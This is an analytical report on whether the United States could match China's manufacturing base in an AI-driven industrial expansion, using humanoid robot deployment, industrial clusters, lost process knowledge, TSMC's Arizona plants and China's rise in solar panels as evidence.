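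Robots from the Chinese company UBTECH have moved, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines, and the company raised its 2026 shipment target for its industrial model to 5,000. But even if all 38,000 humanoids that companies shipped in the first nine months of 2026 had gone to Chinese factories, and each had replaced one worker, they would have replaced fewer than one in 2,500 workers there.

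Reliability is one reason factories hold back from using humanoid robots. A robot that works 99 per cent of the time can cause about five hours of downtime a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, and stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. At $10,000 a minute, five hours would cost $3 million, many times the price of the robot, so customers often want 99.99 per cent reliability. Grant-Chapman and colleagues write that many of the tasks companies show off still need a person to pilot the robot remotely.

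### Chinese and American policy

China's government is trying to create the missing factory customers. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, directs AI research towards physical uses and calls for technological self-reliance in robotics. Cheung's *The Deployment Gap* describes a programme that two central agencies launched in June 2026 to put humanoids to work in factories, warehouses, hospitals and shops. By the end of the year, the agencies wanted to identify over 100 valuable uses and have the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of robots. State-owned companies must provide workplaces and evaluate whether the robots raise productivity.

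The target of tens of thousands of robots is roughly the size of the existing market, so it may mostly change who buys them. State demand was small until recently, with government purchases of humanoids and related systems totaling 214 million yuan (about $30 million) in 2024. Subsidies for robotics were far larger, at over $20 billion in late 2024 and early 2025.

American policy has focused on imports. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve devices that use radio, added all foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of security risks (FCC, 2026). Companies can't import or sell new models of mobile robots on the list, such as humanoids and four-legged robots, unless the Department of War exempts them. Models that already had approval can stay on sale, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). The rule covers robots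 made in any foreign country, including Japan and Germany.

In October 2026, President Trump declared that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threatened national security. He imposed no tariffs but ordered talks with trading partners, with a report due around the end of April 2027. The Commerce Department had found that the United States relies on imports for most types of robots and machinery (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery*, 2026). Earlier that year, the department had reduced metal tariffs on some industrial robots and components.

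The American restrictions might help domestic humanoid makers find customers. But tariffs on machinery and parts would more likely slow an industrial build-up, because American factories would pay more for the machines they needed to expand.

### Whether deployment improves the AI

Cheung argues that China's robot deployments will lead to more deployments, because robots at work produce data that improve the AI and the hardware, and better robots attract more customers. Language models could learn from text on the internet, but no comparable supply of data exists on how to grip a part or recover after dropping it. Grant-Chapman and colleagues expect China's data advantage over its rivals to keep growing.

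China's large robot deployments haven't yet given it the best robot software. *The Robot Deficit*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives the United States a narrow lead in innovation, mainly because of its work in simulation and on models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It also puts China far ahead in industrial capacity and says that large deployments produce a data advantage. The American lead may therefore shrink as China deploys more robots.

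How fast it shrinks depends on what those robots do. An arm that welds the same seam a million times produces very little new information, and a robot that dances in a theme park won't learn to assemble gearboxes. An AI learns much more from a robot that a person pilots through varied tasks, and a company can pay for this training without having any customers. Suppose an American company bought 1,000 humanoids at $100,000 each and paid operators $30 an hour to work 2,000 hours a year. After a year, it would have two million hours of demonstrations for about $160 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

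Experience of rare failures would be harder to buy. If a robot fails once in 10,000 attempts, engineers need very long runs in working factories to see enough failures and fix them. Chinese deployments could be a real advantage here once more of them are in factories, provided the companies share their data. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, so each may see only a small part of the data. A state-backed centre offers incentives to pool it.

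The advantage would matter less if AGI arrived before robots had become reliable, because an AI that could operate robots as well as Binder expects might learn a new factory task from far fewer examples than current systems use.

### From hundreds of thousands of robots to tens of millions

Binder projects that robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years of AGI. Companies now make over 600,000 industrial robots a year and perhaps 50,000 to 60,000 humanoids. Reaching 20 million would take a thirtyfold increase, or about five doublings. Even if China made all of today's robots, its existing plants would supply only about 3 per cent of those 20 million.

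Forecasters who don't assume AGI expect far fewer humanoids. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million in 2030, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. Bank of America also expected 90,000 in 2026, which would require companies to ship more in the last three months of the year than in the first nine.

Most of the extra robots would have to come from new or converted factories. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* compares robots with cars by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If half the capacity were lost in conversion, making 20 million robots a year would take about 2.4 per cent of the world's car-making capacity. American plants alone, which make about a million cars a month, could build that many with 18 per cent of their capacity, and China, which makes about 30 million vehicles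 a year, would need 7 per cent.

Weight is a crude guide because a robot has many more precision moving parts than a car. A humanoid has around 30 powered joints, so 20 million humanoids could need 600 million reducers. This year's industrial robots, with about six joints each, need fewer than 4 million. Some humanoids use simpler gears that are easier to make, but production of gears and motors would still have to grow far more than assembly. China's many parts makers would therefore be a bigger advantage than its lead in finished robots, and the United States would need Japanese and German suppliers to expand just as quickly.

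## Studies of supply-chain depth, industrial clusters and process knowledge

A country that wanted its own robot-parts industry could buy the same machines as China's parts makers and still get less out of them, because factories tend to do better near other factories and experienced workers know things that nobody has written down. Lacking these advantages would slow a late starter, but it is hard to say by how much, or whether AI would remove the problem.

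### Why factories do better near other factories

Many manufacturers build in places where land and labour are expensive, even though they sell to the whole country. Natural advantages such as a port explain only part of this, and economists have suspected since the nineteenth century that being near other firms benefits manufacturers. An industrial cluster, a region where related producers, suppliers and skilled workers are concentrated, has enough customers to keep specialised suppliers in business. Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2010) point out in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* that a firm that needs a specialist to fix a machine will get one sooner and more cheaply in Silicon Valley than in the Nevada desert. Firms in a cluster also share a pool of workers, so they can find people who suit the job. Ideas spread when these workers change employers or talk to each other.

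A new plant's effect on its neighbours is hard to measure because companies choose promising places, where the neighbours might have done well anyway. Greenstone and colleagues addressed this problem using a magazine feature called "Million Dollar Plants", which reported the county a company had chosen for a large new plant and the one or two counties that had narrowly lost. They compared existing plants in the winning counties with those in the runner-up counties.

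In the seven years before the new plant opened, productivity had followed similar trends in the winning and losing counties. Five years after the opening, existing plants in the winning counties were 12 per cent more productive than those in the losing ones, meaning that they made 12 per cent more from the same labour, equipment and materials. That was worth about $430 million of extra output in the average winning county. The estimated effect was negative when the researchers ignored the runners-up and only adjusted for measurable differences between counties, so the result depends heavily on the study design.

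The gains were larger in industries that exchanged workers with the new plant's industry or used similar technology. It made little difference whether a plant's industry bought from or sold to the new plant's industry. This is weak evidence that local suppliers don't matter, because Greenstone and colleagues measured productivity, and they say a nearby supplier mainly makes parts cheaper and faster to get, without changing how much a factory can make from them. The results also varied widely across counties, from large gains to losses.

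If output doubled every year, a 12 per cent gain would be worth about two months of growth. One plant produced that gain, and a region with thousands of related plants might gain much more, but the study doesn't show how much. China's output figures already include some of its advantage from clusters, so adding all of that advantage to the 1.65 ratio would count part of it twice. The extra benefit would come when China built new factories next to existing ones.

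Full automation might weaken the effects that Greenstone and colleagues found. Robots don't need a local labour market, and an AI can pass on what it learns without moving to a rival firm, although parts would still have to be shipped.

### From design to prototype to volume in Shenzhen

Suppose a company developing a new robot joint needs ten prototypes before it has one that works. Building and testing each prototype takes four days once the parts arrive. A workshop across town delivers them in three days, while a foreign supplier takes 17. The company would therefore finish in 70 days with local parts and 210 with foreign ones. That difference of more than four and a half months is longer than the lead the best American AI models have over open-weight ones.

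These numbers are invented, but Shenzhen, the centre of Chinese electronics, has the advantage they illustrate. A company there can change a part, get a new version made nearby and find people who have already worked on similar products. In *Breakneck*, a 2025 book quoted by Econlib, the technology analyst Dan Wang describes the city as a "community of engineering practice". Workers take their skills from one employer to another, and someone who made iPhones may join a competitor and later found a drone business.

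Going from a working prototype to millions of units takes a large pool of industrial engineers. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Apple's analysts expected to need up to nine months to find 8,700 industrial engineers in the United States to oversee iPhone production, while finding them in China took 15 days.

An essay from Brookings, a Washington research institute, argues that Chinese firms have developed a new way of manufacturing, comparable to American mass production and Japanese lean production. It covers goods as different as smartphones and solar cells.

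AI could reduce this advantage by getting designs right sooner. If the joint needed only two prototypes instead of ten, local parts would save four weeks instead of twenty. AI could also do much of the work of those 8,700 engineers. But simulations are least reliable for problems such as wear and dirt, so a new machine would probably still need some physical testing. A large factory would also still need thousands of parts to arrive on time.

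### What happens when production stops

Wang's *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)* divides technology into tools, explicit instructions and process knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down. In his analogy, someone who has never cooked can make a terrible dinner even with a good kitchen and a detailed recipe.

Process knowledge is hard to observe directly, so some of the best evidence comes from cases where people lose it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons depend on skills that pass from person to person. If all the designers retired without training successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapons, even if it had the documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi also wrote in The Independent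 that physicists had badly underestimated the practical work. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

This supports the view that engineering know-how matters, but MacKenzie and Spinardi's stronger claim is untested, since no country has stopped designing such weapons for a generation and then tried again. Their sources may also have exaggerated a little, because retired designers have an interest in saying that their work required skills that blueprints couldn't replace.

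Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied production data for the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner Lockheed began delivering in 1972. Economists had long known that aircraft get cheaper to build as a company builds more of them. Benkard found that Lockheed also gradually lost what it had learned from building earlier aircraft. If costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience (an illustrative rate), losing half its experience raises a company's costs by 25 per cent. A country therefore can't count on still having the skills it had when it last made something in quantity.

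The best-known case of lost process knowledge is Fogbank, a material in the American W76 nuclear warhead. When the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, needed more of it, the old plant was gone. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the agency had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all the experts had retired or left, according to a passage quoted in The Herald. The GAO's report, *Nuclear Weapons*, attributes cost increases and delays to the agency's failure to manage this risk properly.

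Sources disagree about how much of the trouble was due to lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the report shows terrible management rather than a general lack of expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* adds that reestablishing production just needed more emphasis. Both groups had a reason to play down the loss, because supporters of a new warhead were using it to argue for the warhead. But the two explanations could both be true, since a well-run agency would have kept records and trained successors.

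The damage was also limited. The overrun was $69 million, under 3 per cent of the agency's 2006 estimate of $2.7 billion for the whole warhead programme. NNSA later said, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that it had solved all the problems and that the new material was at least as good as the old.

Scientists at Los Alamos traced the trouble partly to an impurity whose importance the original makers apparently hadn't recognised, so better records of what those makers thought they were doing might not have helped. Experiments with the real material solved the problem, and an AI would have needed to run them too.

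### What the United States may have lost

Wang argues in *Breakneck* that China's most important industrial advantage is its experienced workforce. When American companies moved phone and electronics production to China, Chinese managers and workers learned to design and run the factories. The political scientist Henry Farrell writes in his newsletter Programmable Mutter that the importance of process knowledge is the book's biggest lesson, though he admits to being biased because he has studied the subject himself.

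Gary Pisano and Willy Shih of Harvard Business School made a related argument earlier, in *Restoring American Competitiveness* (2009). They warned that the US industrial base had been eroding for decades while the economy appeared to prosper. The country was losing what they call the "industrial commons", the suppliers, skills and production know-how that many companies use and no single company maintains. A company might give up a capability it no longer needs without noticing that firms in other industries will need it later.

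Amazon's Kindle is a good example of how a country can invent a product and be unable to manufacture it. The key technology for its screen came from MIT, but by 2009 nobody could make the device in the United States because the country had lost too many of the necessary capabilities, as Shih explained in Harvard Magazine's *Q&A with Willy C. Shih*. A country that leads in AI could likewise invent robots that it cannot manufacture.

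Pisano and Shih go further and argue that innovation may move with the factories. MIT Technology Review's *Innovation depends on a robust manufacturing sector* (2011) is more cautious, reporting that the ability to innovate sometimes disappears with manufacturing. "Sometimes" seems right, because Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in the United States but has them made in Taiwan.

Soft Machines' *What makes a manufacturing superpower?* suggests that Intel's fall behind TSMC may support Wang's view that Silicon Valley suffered when research lost contact with production. But Intel is a strange example, because it kept its research and chip factories in the same company and still fell behind.

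Wang's case rests mainly on vivid stories instead of statistics, as a review in American Affairs points out. Nobody has measured how much of China's output is due to process knowledge and how much to cheap capital, low wages or the size of its market.

China also had to learn much of its process knowledge from foreigners. *Process knowledge to build manufacturing capabilities* (gulzar05, 2025), a blog post about *Breakneck* and a book on Apple, describes how Apple and other multinationals taught Chinese suppliers over several years of working together. Lean production also spread from Japan, and the Brookings essay says that mostly non-Japanese consultants now teach it worldwide. So process knowledge can move between countries, but it moved slowly in these cases, and the companies that had it wanted to teach it. A Chinese parts maker probably wouldn't want to teach American companies during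 an industrial race between the two countries.

### Whether AI could copy process knowledge

AI might make this kind of learning much faster. It could read every manual and maintenance log a company has, watch experts at work and answer a beginner's questions at any hour. Once a robot had learned a task, its software could run on a million others, and the skill would not be lost when workers retired. That would remove much of the forgetting that Benkard found.

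The clearest sign that AI can spread unwritten skills comes from office work rather than manufacturing. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents who received help from an AI assistant. Productivity rose by about 15 per cent, with most of the gain going to novices, because the assistant passed on what the best agents did. But the agents worked through text conversations, so the company already had a nearly complete record of what they did.

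Factories would have to create that record. In *AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations*, Chavan and Krüger (2026) used worn and external cameras to record experts explaining their work as they did it. Software then turned the video and speech into structured task descriptions that could guide other workers. In a real disassembly job, this captured the order and context of the steps better than still images did. Cameras can't show how hard someone is pressing, but force sensors might.

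Workers may also not want to be recorded, and those who expect a robot to take their jobs have little reason to teach it. Factory operators in *Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) raised concerns about surveillance, the extra work of contributing knowledge, and tension with managers. They also thought using such assistants was not as good as learning from a colleague.

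Knowledge that exists only in a running plant is the hardest to copy. For example, a production line might produce more scrap on humid days, or when a batch mixes parts from two suppliers, and nobody may know why. An AI could probably find such patterns faster than people, but it would need the plant's data. China has more plants to collect data from. An American company could collect data from its own factories and those of willing allies, but this would help less in industries that have mostly left the United States and allied countries.

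### Experiments with AI help in physical work

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the most relevant controlled experiment and found no clear benefit from using language models for physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to do the work with or without language models. Both groups could use the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the work, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

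These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial couldn't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model with expert knowledge can quickly turn a beginner into an expert.

Two small tests at Anthropic show how fast at least the software side of physical work can change. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with no robotics expertise split into two teams and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with the company's AI, Claude, took about half as long as the other team. In *Project Fetch* (2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy then gave the job to a newer Claude model alone.

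| Who did it | Time for four tasks that both teams had completed |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| The newer Claude alone | under 10 minutes |

These tasks included connecting to sensors and writing control programs. The newer model still couldn't get the robot to move the ball precisely, which people could do with a hand controller after some practice. Ilie and colleagues work for the company that sells Claude, but they report this failure openly. Their results suggest that AI may learn to set up factory robots long before it can match a skilled worker's dexterity.

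Researchers have so far studied AI's effects on factory and repair workers much less than on office workers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists consultants, web developers and customer service agents as examples of participants in randomised trials. A German trial with apprentices, registered as *New Technologies and Productivity*, covers IT specialists and clerks. Mechanics and other manual workers seem to find AI useful, since they use tools that handle images and video at twice the average rate, according to a Google report described in PYMNTS's *Blue-Collar Workers Turn to AI, One Photo at a Time*. This usage is evidence of demand but doesn't show whether AI improves the repairs.

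A latecomer's learning time is the important number in the race between countries, because it adds directly to the head start the latecomer needs. If American factories needed a year to reach Chinese standards, the head start needed to offset the manufacturing gap would rise from 8.6 months to about 21. If AI cut that year to three months, the head start would be about 12 months.

China would face delays of its own in chipmaking equipment and the most precise machine parts, where the unwritten know-how is mostly in the Netherlands, Japan and Germany.

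## Skilled workers and the TSMC plants in Arizona

Since 2020, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has reported on its project in Arizona. Its reports help show how long a latecomer takes to learn an industry, which is usually hard to see from outside. In May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced a plant there, with construction to start in 2021 and production in 2024. It expected to spend about $12 billion by 2029, employ over 1,600 people and process 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a plant makes many chips at once.

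### From the announcement to the first chips

Construction began in April 2021, and TSMC ran into trouble when it started to install the equipment. Each machine needs its own supply of power, gases, chemicals and ultra-pure water, and a dirty pipe can ruin the wafers. In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that too few workers had the specialised skills to install the equipment and that production would slip to 2025, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers.

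TSMC wanted visas for about 500 Taiwanese workers, and a pipefitters' union petitioned members of Congress to block them. Arizona's building unions said that their members could do the work and that TSMC was using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper labour. In December 2023 the two sides agreed to work together on training and safety, and TSMC kept the right to bring in foreign specialists.

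Each side had a reason to favor its own account, and both may have been partly right. Intel already made chips in Arizona, so the state had experienced pipefitters, but few people in the United States had fitted out a plant like this one. TSMC also had problems unrelated to skill. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2025 that permits took at least twice as long as in Taiwan and that chemicals cost five times as much.

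TSMC sent about 600 newly hired American engineers to Taiwan, many for a year or more, to train in working plants. The Arizona plant still relied mainly on engineers posted from Taiwan when it started volume production, according to World Journal (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. In mid-2024, about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

TSMC began high-volume production in Arizona in the last quarter of 2024, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Fortune (2023) had reported that TSMC originally hoped to start in late 2024, so the plant roughly met its first schedule after all.

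That schedule was slow by Taiwanese standards. TSMC broke ground on its first plant for the same family of chips in Tainan, Taiwan, in January 2018 and reached volume production there in the first half of 2020. That took a little over two years, compared with about three and a half in Arizona. If output doubled every year, a rival would multiply its output by about 2.4 during the extra fifteen months.

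### Yields and costs compared with Taiwan

The main test of whether the know-how moved is yield, the share of chips that work. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the head of TSMC's American business had said early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. Wei claimed less in January 2026, telling investors that yield or defect density was "almost equal to Taiwan". Kommersant's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США* reports that the finance chief, Wendell Huang, told Reuters in July that yields were no worse than at the flagship Taiwanese plant.

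All these claims come from TSMC managers, and none includes a yield figure. They are still believable, because TSMC would be unlikely to keep expanding a site where too many chips failed, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first plant is now contributing to profits. But Arizona copied a process that engineers in Taiwan had spent years improving, and matching their yield is easier than getting a new process to work.

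Estimates of the extra cost vary from under 10 per cent to several times as much, mainly because they measure different things. TSMC has compared construction costs. The research firm TechInsights has estimated the cost of processing a wafer, and Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD, has described what her company pays as a customer. Kommersant repeats a figure from TSMC's experience of making chips in the United States 25 years ago.

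| What is compared | United States relative to Taiwan | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of buildings and facilities | 4 to 5 times as much | TSMC, 2023 |
| Processing a wafer in Arizona | under 10% more | TechInsights, 2025 |
| Price of Arizona chips to a customer | 5% to 20% more | Su, 2025 |
| Production cost at TSMC's older American plant | 50% more | Kommersant |

The first two figures can both be right, because equipment costs more than buildings and wears out sooner. TSMC has applied for tax breaks on a possible plant in Texas, with a budget of $8.6 billion for buildings and $14 billion for equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. If the buildings would cost a quarter as much in Taiwan and the equipment the same, the Texas plant would cost 40 per cent more than a Taiwanese one. But if the cost of the buildings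 is spread over twenty years and that of the equipment over five, the Texas plant would cost only about 11 per cent more per year.

TSMC expects its plants outside Taiwan, including those in Japan and Germany, to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its gross margin was 67.7 per cent at the time, so it can afford this reduction. A maker of gears or motors with a margin of 10 per cent would find the same reduction much harder to bear.

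American taxpayers also share the cost. The government offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion in direct funding, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with TSMC*. A federal tax credit returns 35% of a company's qualifying spending on a chip plant. If all the spending on the Texas plant qualified, the credit would be worth $7.9 billion, more than the extra $6.4 billion that building in the United States would cost under the assumptions above. A country could hardly subsidise every industry at that rate.

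### The later plants and what still comes from Taiwan

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion, and Kommersant puts the number of planned plants at twelve. By October 2026, the company had finished building the second plant and was installing equipment, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. Workers were building the third plant and preparing the site of the fourth.

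Chipmakers name each generation of technology after a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer technology.

| Plant | Technology | Volume production there | Volume production in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in Arizona | 4 nm | late 2024 | 2022 |
| Second in Arizona | 3 nm | third quarter of 2027 (planned) | late 2022 |
| Third in Arizona | 2 nm or newer | after equipment arrives from September 2027 | late 2025 (2 nm) |
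| Texas (proposed) | 2 nm or newer | 2031 (planned) | late 2025 (2 nm) |

The second plant will trail Taiwan by nearly five years, longer than the first plant did, even though TSMC now has experience in Arizona. Lack of skill explains only part of this gap. In 2023, the plant was due to open in 2026, according to IET's *TSMC delays opening of Arizona chip plant*. TSMC then delayed the opening by a year or two, and TechPowerUp's *TSMC Delays Launch of Arizona Phase 2 Facility* reports that the company had not yet decided which technology to use. Liu said that the decision also depended on American subsidies. TSMC later moved the opening up from 2028 to 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan.

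TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, which has 13 of the company's nearly 20 plants in development, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Huang told Reuters that basic research and the newest technology would always start in Taiwan before moving abroad. Arizona has also depended on Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins chips to each other and to memory. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for a permit for its first packaging plant in Arizona. If Taiwan had been cut off then, the United States would have had working chip plants but would have struggled to turn their wafers into finished AI chips.

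TSMC's Arizona plants are good evidence that know-how can move within a few years when an experienced company wants to transfer it and sends its own people. They are much weaker evidence that know-how could move as quickly in an industry whose leading companies refuse to help, as Chinese parts makers probably would.

Sending experienced workers to new plants also gets harder when many plants start at once. TSMC has over 80,000 employees and had posted about 1,100 of them, just over 1 per cent, to Arizona by mid-2024. If twenty new plants each needed that many experienced people, TSMC would have to send 22,000, more than a quarter of its staff, while keeping its existing plants running. In an industrial explosion, most companies would have this problem at the same time.

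### Training enough people in Arizona

TSMC has therefore begun to train more local workers. World Journal, citing Tucson Local Media, describes apprenticeships of one to two years and, since February 2026, an 11-week course for people with no chipmaking experience. The site has over 3,000 employees and will need nearly 6,000 when three plants are fully running. It may eventually have six plants, and the training programmes are still too small for that many.

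There seem to be enough applicants. Local community colleges have trained 900 people since 2022 in a short introductory course, and another 4,000 who passed the entrance assessment are on a waiting list. More teachers and equipment would presumably shorten that list. Training people to work out why a process has started to fail would take longer, because they need years of experience in a plant.

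A study by McKinsey, the trade group SEMI and the National Science Foundation projects a much larger shortage nationally, of up to 157,000 chip industry workers by 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* (2026). The study also recommends continued government funding for training, which would benefit SEMI's members. Companies could reduce the shortage by raising pay or delaying some of the planned plants.

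More worryingly, the study found that only about 3 per cent of American engineering students go into the chip industry. American universities award roughly 200,000 engineering degrees a year, so the whole industry would get about 6,000 new engineers a year, as many people as TSMC expects to employ at its first three Arizona plants. Chip companies could attract more engineering graduates by competing harder with software firms on pay.

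### Factory workers in the United States and China

Roughly a quarter of America's 13 million manufacturing workers are 55 or older, so several million are likely to retire within a decade. Factories had about 400,000 unfilled posts in 2025, which was around 3 per cent of their workforce and less than half the number in 2022. Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, which belongs to the main manufacturers' lobby, have projected that 1.9 million posts could be unfilled by 2033. That forecast would be too high if factories automated faster or demand fell, because they would then want fewer workers.

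China has eight to nine times as many manufacturing workers as the United States and trains far more people for technical work. Its universities award well over a million engineering degrees a year, and its vocational schools and colleges have more than 30 million students. The standard of training varies widely, and many graduates never work in a factory.

Chinese employers complain of shortages too. In 2016 government ministries forecast that ten priority industries would lack nearly 30 million skilled workers by 2025. Chinese factories kept raising output in those years, so either the forecast was too high or the factories found ways to manage with fewer people. Young people increasingly avoid factory work even when they are unemployed. The average age of migrant workers, who do much of the factory work, rose from under 36 in 2010 to about 43 in 2024.

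China's working-age population (ages 16 to 59) is also shrinking. It fell by nearly 7 million in 2024, to about 858 million. This is a serious problem over several decades, but a fall of 0.8 per cent a year would reduce it by only about 8 per cent in ten years. If an industrial explosion began within that time, China would still have many times the number of factory workers that the United States has.

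### The raid on a battery plant in Georgia

Foreign companies can bring in skills that the United States lacks, but only if their workers can enter the country. On 4 September 2025, immigration agents raided a site in Georgia where the South Korean companies Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building a battery plant, and arrested 475 people, over 300 of them South Korean. Many had come on short-term business visas or visa waivers, some to install or adjust machinery. Officials said they were working illegally, while lawyers for some of them argued that the rules for business visitors allowed such work.

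Most of the South Koreans flew home a week later. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the raid would delay the plant by at least two to three months and that the United States lacked many of the skills needed to build it. If a country's output doubled every year, a delay of two to three months would leave it with 11 to 16 per cent less output than it would otherwise have had. The number of arrests overstates how many specialists the plant relied on, because agents also arrested ordinary construction workers. President Trump later said that foreign companies should bring in experts to train Americans, much as TSMC had done.

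A country can also call back its specialists working abroad. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, had sent more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians home from its factories in India after Chinese officials encouraged limits on the transfer of technology abroad. An American robot industry that relied on visiting Chinese engineers could lose them in the same way.

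### How long the workforce would matter

A chip factory can need far more workers during construction than after it opens. A consultant's model for TSMC's Texas plan projects a peak of 18,134 construction workers, almost nine times the 2,099 permanent jobs. The model supports an application for tax breaks, and the state hasn't audited its projections, but the pattern is plausible for a highly automated plant. Huang also told Reuters that the supply of construction workers was one of the physical limits on how fast TSMC could expand in Arizona.

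The workforce would therefore matter most at the start of an industrial explosion, while people still put up the buildings and connect the machines. AI that directed human labour could ease a shortage of experience by helping an ordinary pipefitter work to a chip plant's standards. It would help less if there were too few workers, and China has far more workers than the United States.

Once robots could run the factories, people would still have to repair the robots. About half a million Americans now maintain and repair industrial machinery. If a tenth of them could be spared for robots, and each could look after 50, they could maintain 2.5 million. The United States has roughly 400,000 industrial robots. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 2.5 million in a little over two and a half years. Retraining other workers or making robots more reliable could delay this limit. If robots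 still couldn't repair each other by the time it was reached, China would be able to keep more robots running than the United States could.

Once robots could install, repair and adjust other robots, the number of workers would have little effect on how fast industry grew. A few experienced people might still be valuable for solving faults the AI had never seen. But TSMC's first Arizona plant needed only about a thousand such people from Taiwan, and an AI that learned from them could pass the knowledge to every other plant.

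## How late entrants took over solar panels, batteries and electric cars

TSMC chose to take its know-how to Arizona, but in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, newcomers overtook producers that were trying to keep their lead. Companies based in OECD countries such as Germany, Japan and the United States made 80 per cent of the world's solar panels in 2005 and under 10 per cent in 2023, according to the OECD. Chinese companies made almost all the rest.

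The success of late entrants in these industries might mean that a country with few robot factories could overtake one with many. It could also mean that new industries go to whichever country already has the most factories. The newcomer in all three industries was China, which was already the world's largest manufacturer by the time it took the lead in batteries and electric cars.

### Solar panels

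Bell Labs, in the United States, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Solar electricity cost $300,000 per megawatt-hour in 1957 and has since fallen to as little as $17 in sunny places, according to *How solar energy became cheap*, Hacker's summary of a book by the energy researcher Gregory Nemet. Nemet credits the United States with inventing the technology, Japan with subsidising rooftop panels in the 1990s, and Germany with a policy that began in 2000 and guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. German demand "catalyzed the learning curve", Nemet says in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Plunging solar energy prices spell bright future for clean electricity*. A learning curve is the fall in unit cost that comes with each doubling of cumulative production.

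Chinese companies had only dabbled in solar power until they saw what they could earn by exporting to Germany, according to Scientific American's *Why China Is Dominating the Solar Industry*. When Spain and Italy added their own incentives, Chinese firms hired foreign experts and bought machinery abroad.

The best known of these firms was Suntech. Its founder, Shi Zhengrong, finished a doctorate in Sydney in 1992 and had so little use for his expertise that he considered opening a restaurant, according to ChinaFile's *The Sun Kings*. He later returned to China and started Suntech with $6 million, and eight companies from the city of Wuxi took 80 per cent of the shares, according to ARENA (2016), Australia's renewable energy agency. Two other Australians helped him set up the factory. One ordered and installed the first production line and trained the staff, and the other made several visits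 of a week or two to adjust the process. TSMC had to send about 1,100 people to its chip factory in Arizona, but solar know-how was much easier to move because the factories were small and fairly simple.

Nahm (2023) explains in *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* that American and European machines already contained much of the critical technology for making solar panels. By 2007, Chinese firms were mass-producing panels at least as efficient as their competitors'. The Chinese firms exported over 90 per cent of their panels. Local governments arranged most of the early support, and the central government created a home market only after the financial crisis had led European governments to cut their subsidies.

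China made under 1 per cent of the world's solar panels when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and over 60 per cent about a decade later. Yearly installations worldwide rose from 319 megawatts in 2001 to 37,561 in 2013. These figures imply that Chinese output grew about 7,000-fold in twelve years, doubling about every 11 months, while the rest of the world's output doubled about every 26 months. At those rates, China passed its rivals' combined output in about eleven years, despite starting with about a hundredth of it.

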